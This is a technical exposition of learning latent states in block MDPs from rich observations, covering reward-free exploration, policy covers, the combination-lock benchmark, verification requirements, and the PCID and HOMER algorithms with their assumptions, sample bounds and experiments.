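# Learning latent state spaces from rich observations with guarantees

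## The block MDP: a few hidden states behind many observations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent, or learner) learns by trial and error how to act well in an environment whose rules it does not know. The classical theory assumes that the agent sees the environment's state directly and that there are not too many states. This assumption fails when the agent sees through a camera. A robot in a small flat may have only forty places to stand, but no two photographs from the same place agree in every pixel, so the number of possible observations is effectively infinite.

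Since the 2010s, theorists have studied environments of this kind, in which a few hidden (latent) states produce a vast number of observations. Their algorithms find the hidden states and learn to reach each of them, in a number of attempts that does not depend on how many observations exist. The standard model for this work is the block Markov decision process, or block MDP.

### States, episodes and policies

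An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has S states and A actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), regardless of how the agent reached s. In the episodic version, each episode lasts H steps, after which the process resets. Each step may give a reward between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed, and its value is its average total reward per episode.

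For a fixed policy π, the transition table determines the probability d^π(s) that an episode passes through state s. The highest probability any policy can achieve, η(s) = max_π d^π(s), is a property of the environment, and it can be tiny. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) gives a five-state example in which the agent can reach one state with probability at most one in a million and cannot reach another at all. The smallest η(s) over all states is the reachability parameter, η_min. Most papers also index states by step, so the same corner of the flat counts as two different states at steps 3 and 4. This multiplies the number of states by at most H and makes the notation much simpler.

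Learning algorithms are usually measured by their sample complexity, the number of episodes after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any such algorithm there is an ordinary MDP on which it needs on the order of (H³SA/ε²)·log(1/δ) episodes. In the MDP used for the proof, the agent waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, then walks down a tree of states to a leaf and picks an action there, which leads to a good or a bad end state with equal probability. For one combination of leaf, action and step, the good state is slightly more likely. The agent can find that combination only by trying them, and there are roughly HSA. The good end state gives a total reward of about H, so a policy that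 is better by ε raises the probability of reaching it by only about ε/H, and detecting a difference that small takes around H²/ε² tries. Multiplying the number of combinations by the tries needed for each gives the H³SA/ε² in the bound.

If the agent treats every observation as a state, the number of possible observations replaces S in the bound. A ten-by-ten-pixel grey image with 256 shades can take more than 10^240 forms. The algorithms that match the lower bound work by counting what happened on earlier visits to the same state. With rich observations, as Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, the agent may never see the same observation twice, in which case the counts stay at one.

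### Blocks that do not overlap

The lower bound is a worst case over all MDPs, so improving on it requires assuming some structure. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, described the relevant structure as the simplest example of a broader model. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named it the block MDP and defined it formally.

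A block MDP has a finite set of S latent states, a finite set of A actions and a set X of observations, which may be infinite. At each step the environment is in some latent state s and draws an observation x from that state's emission distribution q(· | s). The agent sees x but not s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new latent state according to T(· | s, a). A block MDP is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with one added condition called decodability. This condition requires q(· | s) and q(· | s′) to have disjoint supports for any two different states s and s′, so each observation can come from only one state. The observations therefore fall into S separate blocks, and a function φ⋆, the true decoder, which the learner does not know, maps each observation to the state that emitted it.

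This one condition turns the process back into an ordinary MDP whose states are the observations. Suppose the agent sees x and takes action a. The latent state must be φ⋆(x), so the next latent state is s′ with probability T(s′ | φ⋆(x), a), and the probability of seeing x′ next is the sum over all s′ of T(s′ | φ⋆(x), a)·q(x′ | s′). Only one state can emit x′, so every term but one is zero:

P(x′ | x, a) = T(φ⋆(x′) | φ⋆(x), a) · q(x′ | φ⋆(x′)).

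The right-hand side contains nothing from before x, so a policy that uses only the current observation can do as well as one that uses the whole history.

In a general POMDP the argument fails at its first step. If two corridors look identical, the agent cannot tell from the current image which one it is in, and the best action may depend on which door it went through ten steps ago. Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed POMDPs with only 2H states in which any algorithm needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes to find a near-optimal policy with probability above two thirds. The bound holds even if the learner only has to compete with policies that use only the current observation. A second construction gives the same bound when the learner starts with a set of functions that contains the correct long-run value of every action. Both constructions use deterministic transitions and very few distinct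 observations, so the difficulty comes from the ambiguity of the observations alone.

Decodability holds in video games whose screen shows everything that matters, and in grid worlds where each cell looks different. When a single image is ambiguous, enlarging the observation sometimes helps. In a Minecraft example, Misra and colleagues use the whole history of images as the observation. The block MDP does not cover observations that still fail to determine the state. It also excludes distractions that evolve on their own, such as drifting clouds, because it draws each observation afresh from the current state.

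### The class of candidate decoders

Decodability guarantees that a true decoder exists but does little to help find it. In *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025) measured how much block structure alone reduces regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns. They took a finite number n of observations and allowed any assignment of observations to states. Without block structure, there are MDPs on which regret over T steps is at least of order √(nT). With it, their algorithm achieves regret of order √T + n, up to logarithmic factors, under conditions that make random exploration adequate and the states statistically distinguishable. Apart from those factors, n adds a fixed amount of regret instead of multiplying the part that grows with T. They also proved that no algorithm can remove the n term across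 the whole class, because the n observations have to be sorted into their blocks.

Removing the dependence on n requires prior knowledge, which in this literature takes the form of a decoder class Φ, a set of candidate functions from observations to states, such as all those a certain neural network can compute. The accompanying assumption, realizability, is that Φ contains φ⋆. Most of the later algorithms aim for a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, H and log|Φ|, multiplied by 1/ε², with no dependence on the size of X, a target stated in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023).

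The logarithm appears because the chance that a particular wrong decoder fits m samples as well as the true one shrinks exponentially in m, so a number of samples proportional to log|Φ| is enough to rule out every wrong decoder. If Φ contains every function from n observations to S states, it has S^n members, so log|Φ| is n·log S and the sample count depends on n again. The field's main claim, that the sample count does not depend on the number of observations, therefore holds only for a class chosen so that log|Φ| does not grow with n. The guarantees also require that Φ contain the true decoder.

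Krishnamurthy and colleagues had an early result of this type. Their algorithm uses a class of N value functions instead of a class of decoders, and it needs on the order of (SA²H⁶/ε³)·log N episodes, where S here is the number of states at a single step. It works only for deterministic transitions, and it has to check the members of the class one by one, which is infeasible for a class of realistic size.

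### Exploring before there is a goal

Much of this work deliberately leaves out rewards. In reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues formalised for ordinary MDPs, the agent first collects episodes without any reward. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and has to compute a policy within ε of the best from the stored data. The same dataset must work for every reward function. This suits engineers who revise their reward functions by trial and error, but it requires at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, a factor of S more than learning for one reward function fixed in advance.

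For each state and each step, their method defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, trains a standard learner on it, and keeps the policies the learner produces. It then runs a random mixture of all the policies and records what happens. The guarantee excludes states that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²), because such states can hardly change any policy's value.

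A policy cover is a set of policies that together reach every state about as well as possible. With one, the agent can gather data everywhere and then optimise any reward. Definitions vary in how often the policies must reach each state. Du and colleagues require some policy in the set to reach each state s with probability at least η(s) − ε. Misra and colleagues require a probability of at least α·η(s) for a fixed α. Mhammedi and colleagues require the same, but only for states with η(s) of at least ε. If ε = 0.05, α = ½ and the best policy reaches a state 4 per cent of the time, a set of policies that never reaches that state can still be a cover under the first and third definitions. The second requires some policy to reach it at least 2 per cent of the time.

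The method of Jin and colleagues becomes circular when states are hidden. Its invented reward is given when the agent is in state s, so it needs a decoder to recognise s. But a decoder learned from data can tell two states apart only if the data contain observations from both, and to collect those the agent must already know how to reach them. Misra and colleagues treat this coupling as the central difficulty of the subject. PCID (Du and colleagues) and HOMER (Misra and colleagues) address it by alternating between exploration and decoding. At the first step there is little to decode, so the agent explores one step ahead, learns a decoder for what it finds there, uses the decoder to build policies that reach each of the new states, and explores from those states. PCID finds hidden states by predicting the previous step, while HOMER finds them by telling real transitions from shuffled ones.

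### The combination lock

Du and colleagues tested their algorithm on a combination lock small enough to analyse by hand, with H levels, three latent states per level and four actions. Two of the states at each level are live and the third is dead. In a live state, one action leads to the first live state of the next level, another leads to the second, and the other two lead to the dead state, from which the agent can't get back to a live one. The environment assigns the actions at random, separately for each state, so knowing the right actions at one level doesn't help at the next. At the last level, two of the four actions in each live state give a reward of 1 half the time, and no other action gives a reward.

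At every level, two of the four actions keep the agent alive, so 2^H of the 4^H action sequences can earn a reward. Random play finds one with probability 2^−H, which is about one in a million for H = 20 and one in 10^15 for H = 50. No reward along the way shows that a sequence is going well.

In a stochastic version, each of the two good actions takes the agent to the wrong live state with probability 0.1. The agent then needs a decoder, because the right actions differ between the two live states and it must use its observation at every level to tell which one it is in. In the deterministic lock, it can memorise a sequence of actions and ignore the observations.

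The agent sees a string of H + 3 bits. Three of them mark the latent state and the other H are coin flips. For H = 50 there are about 3.4 × 10^15 possible strings and about 150 latent states. A linear function of the three informative bits decodes the latent state perfectly, but the learner does not know which bits those are. In another variant, Gaussian noise blurs the three informative bits, so decodability fails.

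In the lock, the live states are easy to reach with the right policy, but that policy is hard to find. Even in the stochastic version, some policy reaches any chosen live state with probability 0.9 at any level after the first, because the agent can correct for earlier slips. So η_min is 0.9, which is high for a stochastic environment. Yet an agent acting at random survives to level 30 only about once in 500 million episodes. Nearly every observation it records there comes from the dead state, so it can't learn to tell the live states apart. If the agent instead has a policy for each of the three states at some level, it can pick one of the three at random, follow it, and then take a random action. It will be alive at the next level one time in three, however deep that level is.

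### What a verifier needs

A learned latent model (the estimated transition probabilities between the discovered states, together with the decoder) resembles the finite models that engineers have long used in formal verification. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) describe the usual method, which is to build a finite model that captures every possible behaviour of the real system, then use standard model-checking software to check whether the model meets a specification. The specification might require the probability of reaching a failure state to stay below one in ten thousand. The result carries over to the real system only if the finite model meets four requirements.

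A model used for verification must include every reachable state. If it lacks a failure state, the computed probability of failure is zero even if the real system can fail. Verification tools therefore err on the side of including too much. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, a 2026 paper on camera-based controllers, uses boxes to enclose all the states the system could reach and checks that the boxes stay clear of the unsafe region. *DARSY* (2026), a tool that builds finite models from data, sends every successor that the model does not list to a sink state, which can only lower the computed probability of success. A policy cover has no such safeguard. In the example above, a cover with tolerance 0.05 could miss a state that the agent can reach 4 per cent of the time, which is 400 times the failure rate that the specification allows.

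It is dangerous to map an observation from a failure state to a safe one, because the model then leads us to certify an unsafe system. Reed and colleagues note that most methods that plan in a learned latent space offer no guarantee against this, and they restrict their encoder's architecture so that it provably maps unsafe regions correctly. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) takes a statistical approach, building its model of perception from sample runs that pair the true trajectory with the estimated one.

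The errors in the transition probabilities also need a bound. A common device is the interval MDP, which replaces each probability with a range. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the analysis must then treat the remaining uncertainty as an adversary's choice. The ranges must also hold all at once. *DARSY* computes each range from counts, using a confidence interval for a success probability, and divides the permitted chance of error equally among the ranges. A lock with 50 levels has about 150 × 4 × 3 = 1,800 transition probabilities, so 99 per cent confidence in the whole table allows each range an error chance of about six in a million. Each range must also be valid from every point that the model lumps into one state, not just for an average point. Decodability ensures this if the decoder doesn't mix blocks, because all observations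 in a block share exactly the same transition probabilities.

Finally, the statement should hold for every controller in a stated set. An ordinary sample-complexity guarantee concerns only the policy that the learner returns. Reed and colleagues include the controller in the dynamics they model, so a new controller needs a new model. In an exact block MDP, one model can cover every observation-based policy. Each observation is a fresh draw from the current state, so a policy that reacts to fine details of the image behaves, at the level of latent states, like a policy that picks its action at random with fixed odds. The highest failure probability over all observation-based policies therefore equals the highest over policies on the S latent states, which a routine calculation finds. Reward-free exploration fits this requirement well because the most dangerous controller is the best policy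 for a reward of 1 on entering the failure state. But the data identify that controller's failure probability only to within ε, and the number of episodes grows as 1/ε². Bounding failure at one in ten thousand requires an ε smaller than that, which multiplies the rest of the bound by more than 10^8.

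## PCID: finding hidden states by predicting the previous step

PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding) alternates between exploring and decoding, one level at a time, without using rewards. Du and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the same state, so there is nothing to learn at level 1.

At every later level, the hard part is sorting the observations into states. PCID groups them by where the agent probably came from, without making strong assumptions about how each state produces its images. Grouping by appearance needs such assumptions, because two photographs of different corners of a flat may look more alike than two photographs of the same corner by day and by night.

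### The backward probability vector

Suppose the agent is in state s at level h − 1 and takes action a with probability ν(s, a), and then lands in state s′ at level h. Bayes's rule gives the probability that it came from s by action a:

b(s, a | s′) = T(s′ | s, a)·ν(s, a) / Σ T(s′ | s̃, ã)·ν(s̃, ã),

where the sum runs over all states s̃ at level h − 1 and all actions ã. If S is the number of states at a single level, there are up to SA such probabilities for each s′. Together they form its backward probability vector.

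The second level of the stochastic lock is a small example. The agent starts in a live state and tries its four actions equally often. The first action leads to live state 1 with probability 0.9 and to live state 2 with probability 0.1, the second action does the reverse, and the other two lead to the dead state. The backward vectors are (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) for live state 1, (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) for live state 2, and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for the dead state. The absolute differences between the two live states' vectors add up to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. By the same measure, each live state's vector is 2 from the dead state's, the largest possible distance between two probability vectors.

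The agent can't compute these vectors directly because it doesn't see s′, but it can recover them with least-squares regression. Each episode yields an observation x′ at level h and a record of the previous state and action. PCID encodes this state-action pair as a vector with a 1 in that pair's position and 0 everywhere else. It then fits a function g to predict the vector from x′ by minimizing mean squared error.

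Under squared error, the best prediction of a random vector is its mean. If the vector has one 1 and the rest 0s, its mean lists the probability that the 1 falls in each position. So the best prediction from x′ is the probability of each previous pair given x′. In a block MDP, x′ depends only on the state s′ that emitted it, so it carries no information about the past beyond the identity of s′. The best prediction is therefore the backward vector of s′, which is the same for every observation in the block.

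In the example, predicting (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) for live state 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.18. A function that made the same prediction for both live states could do no better than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), with an error of 0.5. The fit therefore improves when g separates the live states. Using the coin-flip bits doesn't improve it, because they are unrelated to the action the agent took.

This argument needs a slightly stronger realizability assumption than usual. For every level and every way of assigning vectors to states, the class G from which PCID picks g must contain a function that maps each observation to the vector assigned to its state. Combining each decoder in Φ with every table of S vectors produces such a class. Its effective log-size is log|Φ| plus a term of roughly S²A, the number of entries in the table.

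### One level, step by step

To collect data at level h, the agent picks one of its policies for level h − 1 at random, follows it, and then takes a random action. Each discovered state has its own policy, so every previous state–action pair appears with probability at least about η_min/(SA). This balance helps keep the backward vectors of different states apart. In the example, if the agent had taken the first action 99 times for every time it took the second, the backward vectors of the two live states would be only 0.16 apart.

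PCID runs this mixture for a batch of episodes, uses its existing decoder to label the state at level h − 1, and fits g. It then runs a second batch and applies g to each new observation. The outputs are points in SA dimensions that form a tight cluster for each latent state. To find the clusters, PCID picks any point as the centre of a new state, removes every point within distance τ of it, and repeats until no points remain. The new decoder assigns an observation x to the state whose centre is nearest to g(x).

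In a third batch, PCID decodes the observations at both levels and counts how often each state and action led to each new state. These frequencies extend the latent model by one level. PCID then uses dynamic programming to plan a policy for reaching each new state. It gives that state a value of 1 and every other state at level h a value of 0, then works back to level 1, choosing the action with the highest expected value in each state.

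Planning from the start each time is necessary because a good policy for one level can't always be built by adding a step to a good policy for the level before. Misra and colleagues give a small block MDP in which the best policy for reaching one state begins with an action that no best policy for reaching the previous level's states uses.

### When two states look the same from behind

PCID can't separate two states whose backward vectors are equal. Suppose every state and action at the previous step leads to state P 30 per cent of the time and to state Q 70 per cent of the time. Arriving in P then gives the same information about the previous state and action as arriving in Q, so PCID merges them. If the best action is left in P and right in Q, no single action is best throughout the merged state.

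Du and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call γ-separability. For some γ > 0, any two different states at the same level must have backward vectors at least γ apart, where the vectors are computed with a uniform distribution over previous states and actions. In the stochastic lock, γ is 1.6 at every level.

The choice of a uniform distribution makes little difference to what the assumption rules out. Du and colleagues prove that if two vectors coincide under the uniform distribution, they coincide under every other distribution, so collecting the data differently would not help. If the vectors differ under the uniform distribution, they differ under any distribution that gives every previous pair some probability, although the gap may shrink. If each pair has probability at least p, the gap is at least pγ/2. The assumption does restrict the environment. Misra and colleagues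 present an algorithm, HOMER, that does not need it, and they construct block MDPs on which PCID fails.

### What the theorem guarantees

With high probability, the states that PCID discovers match the true states one to one at every level, and three bounds hold under that matching. A fresh observation from any true state decodes correctly with probability at least 1 − ε_f. For every state and action, the absolute errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up to at most ε_p. PCID's policy for each state s′ reaches it with probability at least η(s′) − ε. The decoding bound applies to a randomly drawn observation, so a small fixed set of observations in each block may always decode wrongly, which matters if we want to use the model to bound a probability of failure.

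The first two errors bound the third. Over an episode, the chance that the decoder gets at least one observation wrong is at most Hε_f, and errors in the transition table add at most ε_p per step. The proof counts each kind of error twice, so ε is at most 2H(ε_f + ε_p). When the learned model is used to plan for a reward that depends only on the latent state, the resulting policy falls short of the best by an amount of order H(ε_f + ε_p). If the reward depends on finer details of the observation, planning on latent states isn't enough, but the policy cover can still collect data from every reachable latent state for another learning algorithm.

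PCID trains on its own decoded states, so a mistake in decoding level 5 puts a wrong label into the regression for level 6. Du and colleagues show that a decoder with error rate ε_f shifts the backward vectors by an amount of order S³A²ε_f/η_min². If ε_f is small enough, this shift is small compared with the gaps between the vectors, and the clusters stay separate. The new decoder's accuracy then depends on how many fresh episodes it learned from, so decoding errors don't grow from level to level.

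The clustering threshold has to be smaller than those gaps. The proof sets τ = η_min·γ/(30SA), but the theorem in the main text omits the factor η_min. The proof guarantees a gap of only η_min·γ/(4SA) between points from different states, so the theorem's threshold can exceed the gap once η_min falls below about 0.13. Anyone implementing the algorithm should use the threshold from the proof.

### The cost with random transitions

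Adding up the batches over all levels, the number of episodes is of order

S⁴A⁴H²·log|G| / (ε·η_min³·γ²) + S²AH³ / (η_min·ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term for clustering. The first part pays for the regressions and the second for the transition table. The number of possible observations appears nowhere.

The formula holds only when ε is at most of order η_min³·γ/(S⁴A³H), so even a user who needs only a rough cover must run enough episodes for a fine one. At the largest ε allowed, the second term becomes S¹⁰A⁷H⁵/(η_min⁷·γ²), and halving η_min multiplies it by 128. For the stochastic lock with H = 20, leaving out constants and logarithms, ε can be at most about 10⁻⁵, and estimating the transitions then takes about 10¹⁴ episodes per level. In the experiments, 300 episodes per level were enough to earn half the best possible reward, which is a much looser goal.

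Du and colleagues think the exponents could be lowered, but they argue that this approach must depend on η_min to some degree. Their example has one action and two states at the earlier level. The first leads to either of two new states with probability 0.5 each, and the second leads to them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The new states can be told apart only through visits to the second earlier state. If both earlier states are equally common, the backward vectors of the new states are 0.95 apart. If no policy reaches the second earlier state with probability above 0.001, they are at most about 0.003 apart, and the regression has to be accurate enough to detect this gap.

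### Deterministic transitions

PCID becomes much more efficient when each state and action lead to one fixed next state, even if the observations are random. The agent can then reach any reachable state with certainty by a fixed sequence of actions, so η_min = 1. Separability also holds automatically. Each previous state–action pair leads to only one state, so it has positive probability in only one backward vector. The backward vectors of two different states therefore never overlap, and their ℓ1 distance is exactly 2, so γ = 2.

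Du and colleagues give a simpler version of the algorithm for this case. It stores one action sequence for each discovered state. The sequence determines which state the agent is in, so the algorithm needs no decoder to label the previous state. To find the states at the next level, PCID extends every stored sequence by every action and runs each extension many times. All the observations from one extension come from a single latent state, so PCID can average g over them. This average can be accurate even when g is noisy on individual observations, so the regression needs far less data than before. PCID then clusters the averages, of which there are at most SA, with a fixed threshold of 0.01. Each cluster is treated as one state, and any sequence in it serves as the policy for that state.

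The cover is exact (ε = 0) because, if the clustering is right, each stored sequence reaches its state every time, and there are no transition probabilities to estimate. The only remaining uncertainty is the small failure probability δ. The procedure takes on the order of S²A²H·log|G| episodes, and finding a policy within ε of the best for a reward that depends on the latent state takes about SAH³/ε² more. Du and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound for deterministic dynamics of order S³AH⁸/ε⁵, though the two results measure the size of the function class differently.

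### Results on the combination lock

The experiments with perfectly decodable observations used the lock with H + 3 bits, which Du and colleagues call Lock-Bernoulli. PCID searched over linear functions, fitted by ordinary least squares. Linear functions satisfy realizability here because exactly one of the three informative bits is 1, and a linear function can assign any vector to each position of that 1. The implementation departed from the theory by using k-means clustering, which needs the number of clusters k as an input, and by reusing one batch of n episodes per level for the regression, the clustering and the transition estimates.

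Both competing algorithms had direct access to the latent state. One was an optimistic form of Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and the optimistic version adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. Du and colleagues didn't expect any algorithm to beat it because it has near-optimal guarantees for small MDPs. The other was Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that currently looks best but occasionally takes a random one.

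Each algorithm ran for 100,000 episodes on 25 randomly drawn versions of each lock. A run counted as a success once its average reward so far reached 0.25, half the best possible value. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning solved short locks but failed at H = 15 and above, even though it could see the states. At H = 15, random play survives about once in 33,000 episodes and receives a reward half of those times, so 100,000 random episodes would yield one or two rewards. Given a million episodes, Q-learning solved H = 15 after about 170,000, and the number of episodes it needed grew exponentially with H.

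PCID needed about five times as many episodes as the optimistic learner at every length. The number of episodes grew almost in proportion to H, with a fitted exponent of 1.05 for both deterministic and stochastic transitions, far below what the bounds allow. This makes sense if each level needs roughly the same number of episodes at any depth. With n = 300, PCID uses about 6,000 episodes to explore a lock with 20 levels.

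The factor of five makes PCID look slightly better than it is, because Du and colleagues set k to 3, the true number of states per level, and picked the best n for each lock length after trying ten values. The lock is also close to ideal for the algorithm, with η_min = 0.9 and γ = 1.6 even in the stochastic version. These runs show that PCID can handle long horizons and many irrelevant bits, but they don't test it on states that are hard to reach or hard to tell apart, where the bound is worst. PCID's performance fell as the noise grew in the variant with Gaussian noise.

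### Setting the number of clusters too low

Du and colleagues tested how much the choice of k and n matters by varying both on the stochastic lock with H = 20. The best setting was k = 3 and n = 300. The algorithm failed when either was too low, but its reward fell only gradually as either increased past its best value.

With k = 2, at least two of the three states at each level must share a label. At level 2, where the backward vectors are known exactly, k-means has the lowest loss when it merges the two live states, since they are closer to each other than to the dead state and the dead state has twice as many observations as either. A policy that can't tell the live states apart must take the same action in both. The lock draws two good actions separately for each live state, so at about one level in six the two states have no good action in common, and every action leads to the dead state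 from at least one of them. A lock with 20 levels has about three such levels. Each one also reduces the data for later levels, because the policies that collect it often end up in the dead state.

If k is too high, k-means splits the observations of one state between two labels. Both labels have the same transition probabilities, so the agent still reaches the state and only wastes some episodes on the duplicate label. The implementation lowers k whenever a cluster has fewer than 30 points but never raises it, so it can't correct a guess that was too low.

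The clustering routine in the theory doesn't need k, but its threshold τ also affects how many states it finds. If τ is too large, the routine merges distinct states, and the right value depends on γ and η_min, which the agent can't observe. A merged state has a decoder label, a row of transition probabilities and a policy, like any other state, so the mistake can't be detected from PCID's output.

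## HOMER: finding hidden states by telling real transitions from shuffled ones

PCID can't act differently in two states that have the same backward vector. HOMER (Misra et al., 2019) also gives such states a single label, but its policies take the observation itself as input, so they can choose different actions in the two states. HOMER uses the labels only as targets for exploration, so the labels don't have to separate every state.

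### Kinematic inseparability

For a label to work as a target, a policy that reaches it as often as possible must also reach every state behind it as often as possible. Misra and colleagues define a way of grouping observations that has this property. As before, P(x′ | x, a) is the probability of seeing x′ after taking action a on seeing x. For any distribution u over previous observations and actions, PCID's backward probability carries over from states to observations:

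b_u(x, a | x′) = P(x′ | x, a)·u(x, a) / Σ P(x′ | x̃, ã)·u(x̃, ã).

Two observations x₁ and x₂ are backward kinematically inseparable if b_u(x, a | x₁) = b_u(x, a | x₂) for every x and a, and for every distribution u that gives all observation-action pairs some probability. They are forward kinematically inseparable if P(x″ | x₁, a) = P(x″ | x₂, a) for every x″ and a. If both conditions hold, the observations are kinematically inseparable.

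The backward condition holds exactly when there is a constant c such that P(x₁ | x, a) = c·P(x₂ | x, a) for every x and a. Observations from the same latent state always satisfy it, with c equal to the ratio of their emission probabilities. They also satisfy the forward condition, so there are never more inseparable groups than states. Full inseparability merges states only when no data could tell them apart, but backward inseparability can also merge states that differ in where they lead. For example, the states P and Q of the previous section form one backward group even if they lead to quite different places, because they follow every state and action 30 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively.

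The constant c explains why one policy is enough for a whole group. The probability that a policy π sees x₁ is a sum over everything it might have done one step earlier:

d^π(x₁) = Σ d^π(x, a)·P(x₁ | x, a) = c·Σ d^π(x, a)·P(x₂ | x, a) = c·d^π(x₂).

Since c doesn't depend on π, a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching x₂ also maximizes it for x₁ and every other observation in the group. The same policy is optimal when the reward is 1 for reaching any observation in the group.

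### Real and impostor transitions

Like PCID, HOMER works forward one level at a time. At level h, it already has policies that cover level h − 1. It picks one at random, follows it, takes a random action, and records the observation x, the action a and the next observation x′. It does this twice and then flips a coin. On heads, it stores the first transition unchanged and marks it as real. On tails, it replaces the first transition's x′ with the one from the second run and marks the result as an impostor, even though the resulting transition may well be possible.

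HOMER then trains a classifier, by least squares, to predict whether a stored transition is real. The classifier has the form

f(x, a, x′) = w(φ_F(x), a, φ_B(x′)),

where φ_F and φ_B are members of the decoder class Φ that map each observation to one of N labels, and w is a table with one number for each combination of label, action and label. This is a discrete bottleneck: x′ can influence the prediction only through its label. The labels that φ_B assigns become the targets for exploration at level h.

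The optimal classifier shows why these labels are the right ones. Let ρ(x′) be the overall probability that the data collection produces x′. Given x and a, a real transition ends in x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a), and an impostor does so with probability ρ(x′). The coin is fair, so the probability that the transition is real is

f⋆(x, a, x′) = P(x′ | x, a) / (P(x′ | x, a) + ρ(x′)) = T(s′ | s, a) / (T(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′)),

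where s and s′ are the latent states behind x and x′. The second equality holds because the emission probability of x′ multiplies every term and cancels.

Suppose the trained classifier equals f⋆ and φ_B gives x₁ and x₂ the same label. Then f⋆ has the same value for both, for every x and a. This value determines the ratio of P(x′ | x, a) to ρ(x′), so the ratio is the same for both, which is the backward condition with c = ρ(x₁)/ρ(x₂). Two observations can therefore share a label only if they are backward inseparable. The argument holds only if every previous observation and action can appear in the data, so HOMER must cover level h − 1 first.

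At the second level of Du and colleagues' stochastic lock, random actions lead to each of the two live states a quarter of the time and to the dead state half the time. When x′ comes from live state 1, f⋆ is about 0.78, 0.29, 0 and 0 for the four actions in turn. The values are 0.29, 0.78, 0 and 0 for live state 2, and 0, 0, 0.67 and 0.67 for the dead state. The classifier needs three labels because these values differ across the three states.

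### A policy for each label

For each label, HOMER defines a reward of 1 for seeing an observation with that label at level h. It maximises this reward with an existing method, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which chooses the rule for level h − 1 first and works back to level 1.

To choose the rule for level t, the agent follows a random policy from the cover for that level, takes a random action, then follows the rules already chosen for later levels and records the reward. This is a contextual bandit problem, a one-step decision in which the learner sees a context, picks an action and learns only that action's reward. PSDP scores each rule in a policy class Π by adding up the rewards from the episodes in which the rule picks the same action as the random choice. This happens about once in A episodes, so PSDP multiplies the total by A to make the estimate unbiased. It then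 chooses the rule with the highest score.

PSDP needs the cover because it chooses the rule for level t before the rules for earlier levels, which determine how the agent gets there. A policy picked at random from a cover of N policies with factor α visits each state at least α/N times as often as any policy can. So if the chosen rule falls short of the best by Δ on the training data, it falls short by at most NΔ/α whichever policy leads the agent to level t.

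PCID plans inside its estimated transition table, so it needs no new episodes for this step. HOMER needs a new batch of episodes for every rule, or roughly NH²/2 batches over all levels. In return, errors in one level's labels never enter the policies or the training data for later levels.

### Assumptions and cost

HOMER's inputs include N, which must be at least the number of kinematically inseparable groups, and η, which must be at most η_min. The learner doesn't observe the number of groups or η_min. In the 2020 conference version, Misra and colleagues suggest doubling N and halving η until the final policy stops improving.

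The classifier class must be realizable, meaning it contains f⋆ for every distribution ρ that gives each state some probability. It is enough for Φ to contain a decoder that tells the inseparable groups apart. The policy class Π must be complete, meaning it contains the best rule for the current level, for every level, every set of later rules and every reward that HOMER might define. This is stronger than containing the best policy, because the later rules may be imperfect and PSDP still has to find the best response to them. Under block structure, the chance of reaching a label later depends only on the current latent state and action, so for HOMER's invented rewards it is enough for Π to combine every decoder in Φ with every table that assigns an action to each state.

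Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policies for each level reach every state at least half as often as any policy can. A final run of PSDP with the real reward then gives a policy within ε of the best in the class, where the total reward per episode is at most 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is of order

N⁸A⁴H/η³ + N⁶A³H·log(|Φ|/δ)/η³ + (N⁵H⁴A/η² + N²H³A/ε²)·log(|Π|/δ).

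The first two terms are the samples needed to train the classifiers, and the last bracket is the samples needed to learn the policies. The printed theorem has A instead of A³ in the second term, but the batch size in the algorithm gives A³.

The factor 1/η³ comes from the step that turns classifier error into missed visits. If the classifier's mean squared error is Δ, the probability that HOMER's best policy for a state s reaches it can fall short of η(s) by an amount of order N³A^{3/2}·√(Δ/η(s)). To keep this shortfall below half of η(s), Δ must be of order η³/(N⁶A³). Since the error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the number needed scales as 1/η³. HOMER's policies are always compared with the best possible policy, so the factor of one half does not compound from level to level.

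Halving η_min multiplies HOMER's bound by at most 8, compared with 128 for PCID's bound at its coarsest permitted accuracy, and HOMER's bound does not depend on γ. These are upper bounds under different assumptions, and Misra and colleagues call them incomparable. HOMER's theorem also guarantees less about the latent model. It covers the policies but, unlike PCID's theorem, does not bound decoding errors or errors in the transition probabilities, and a verifier would need both bounds.

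### Counterexamples to inverse models and PCID

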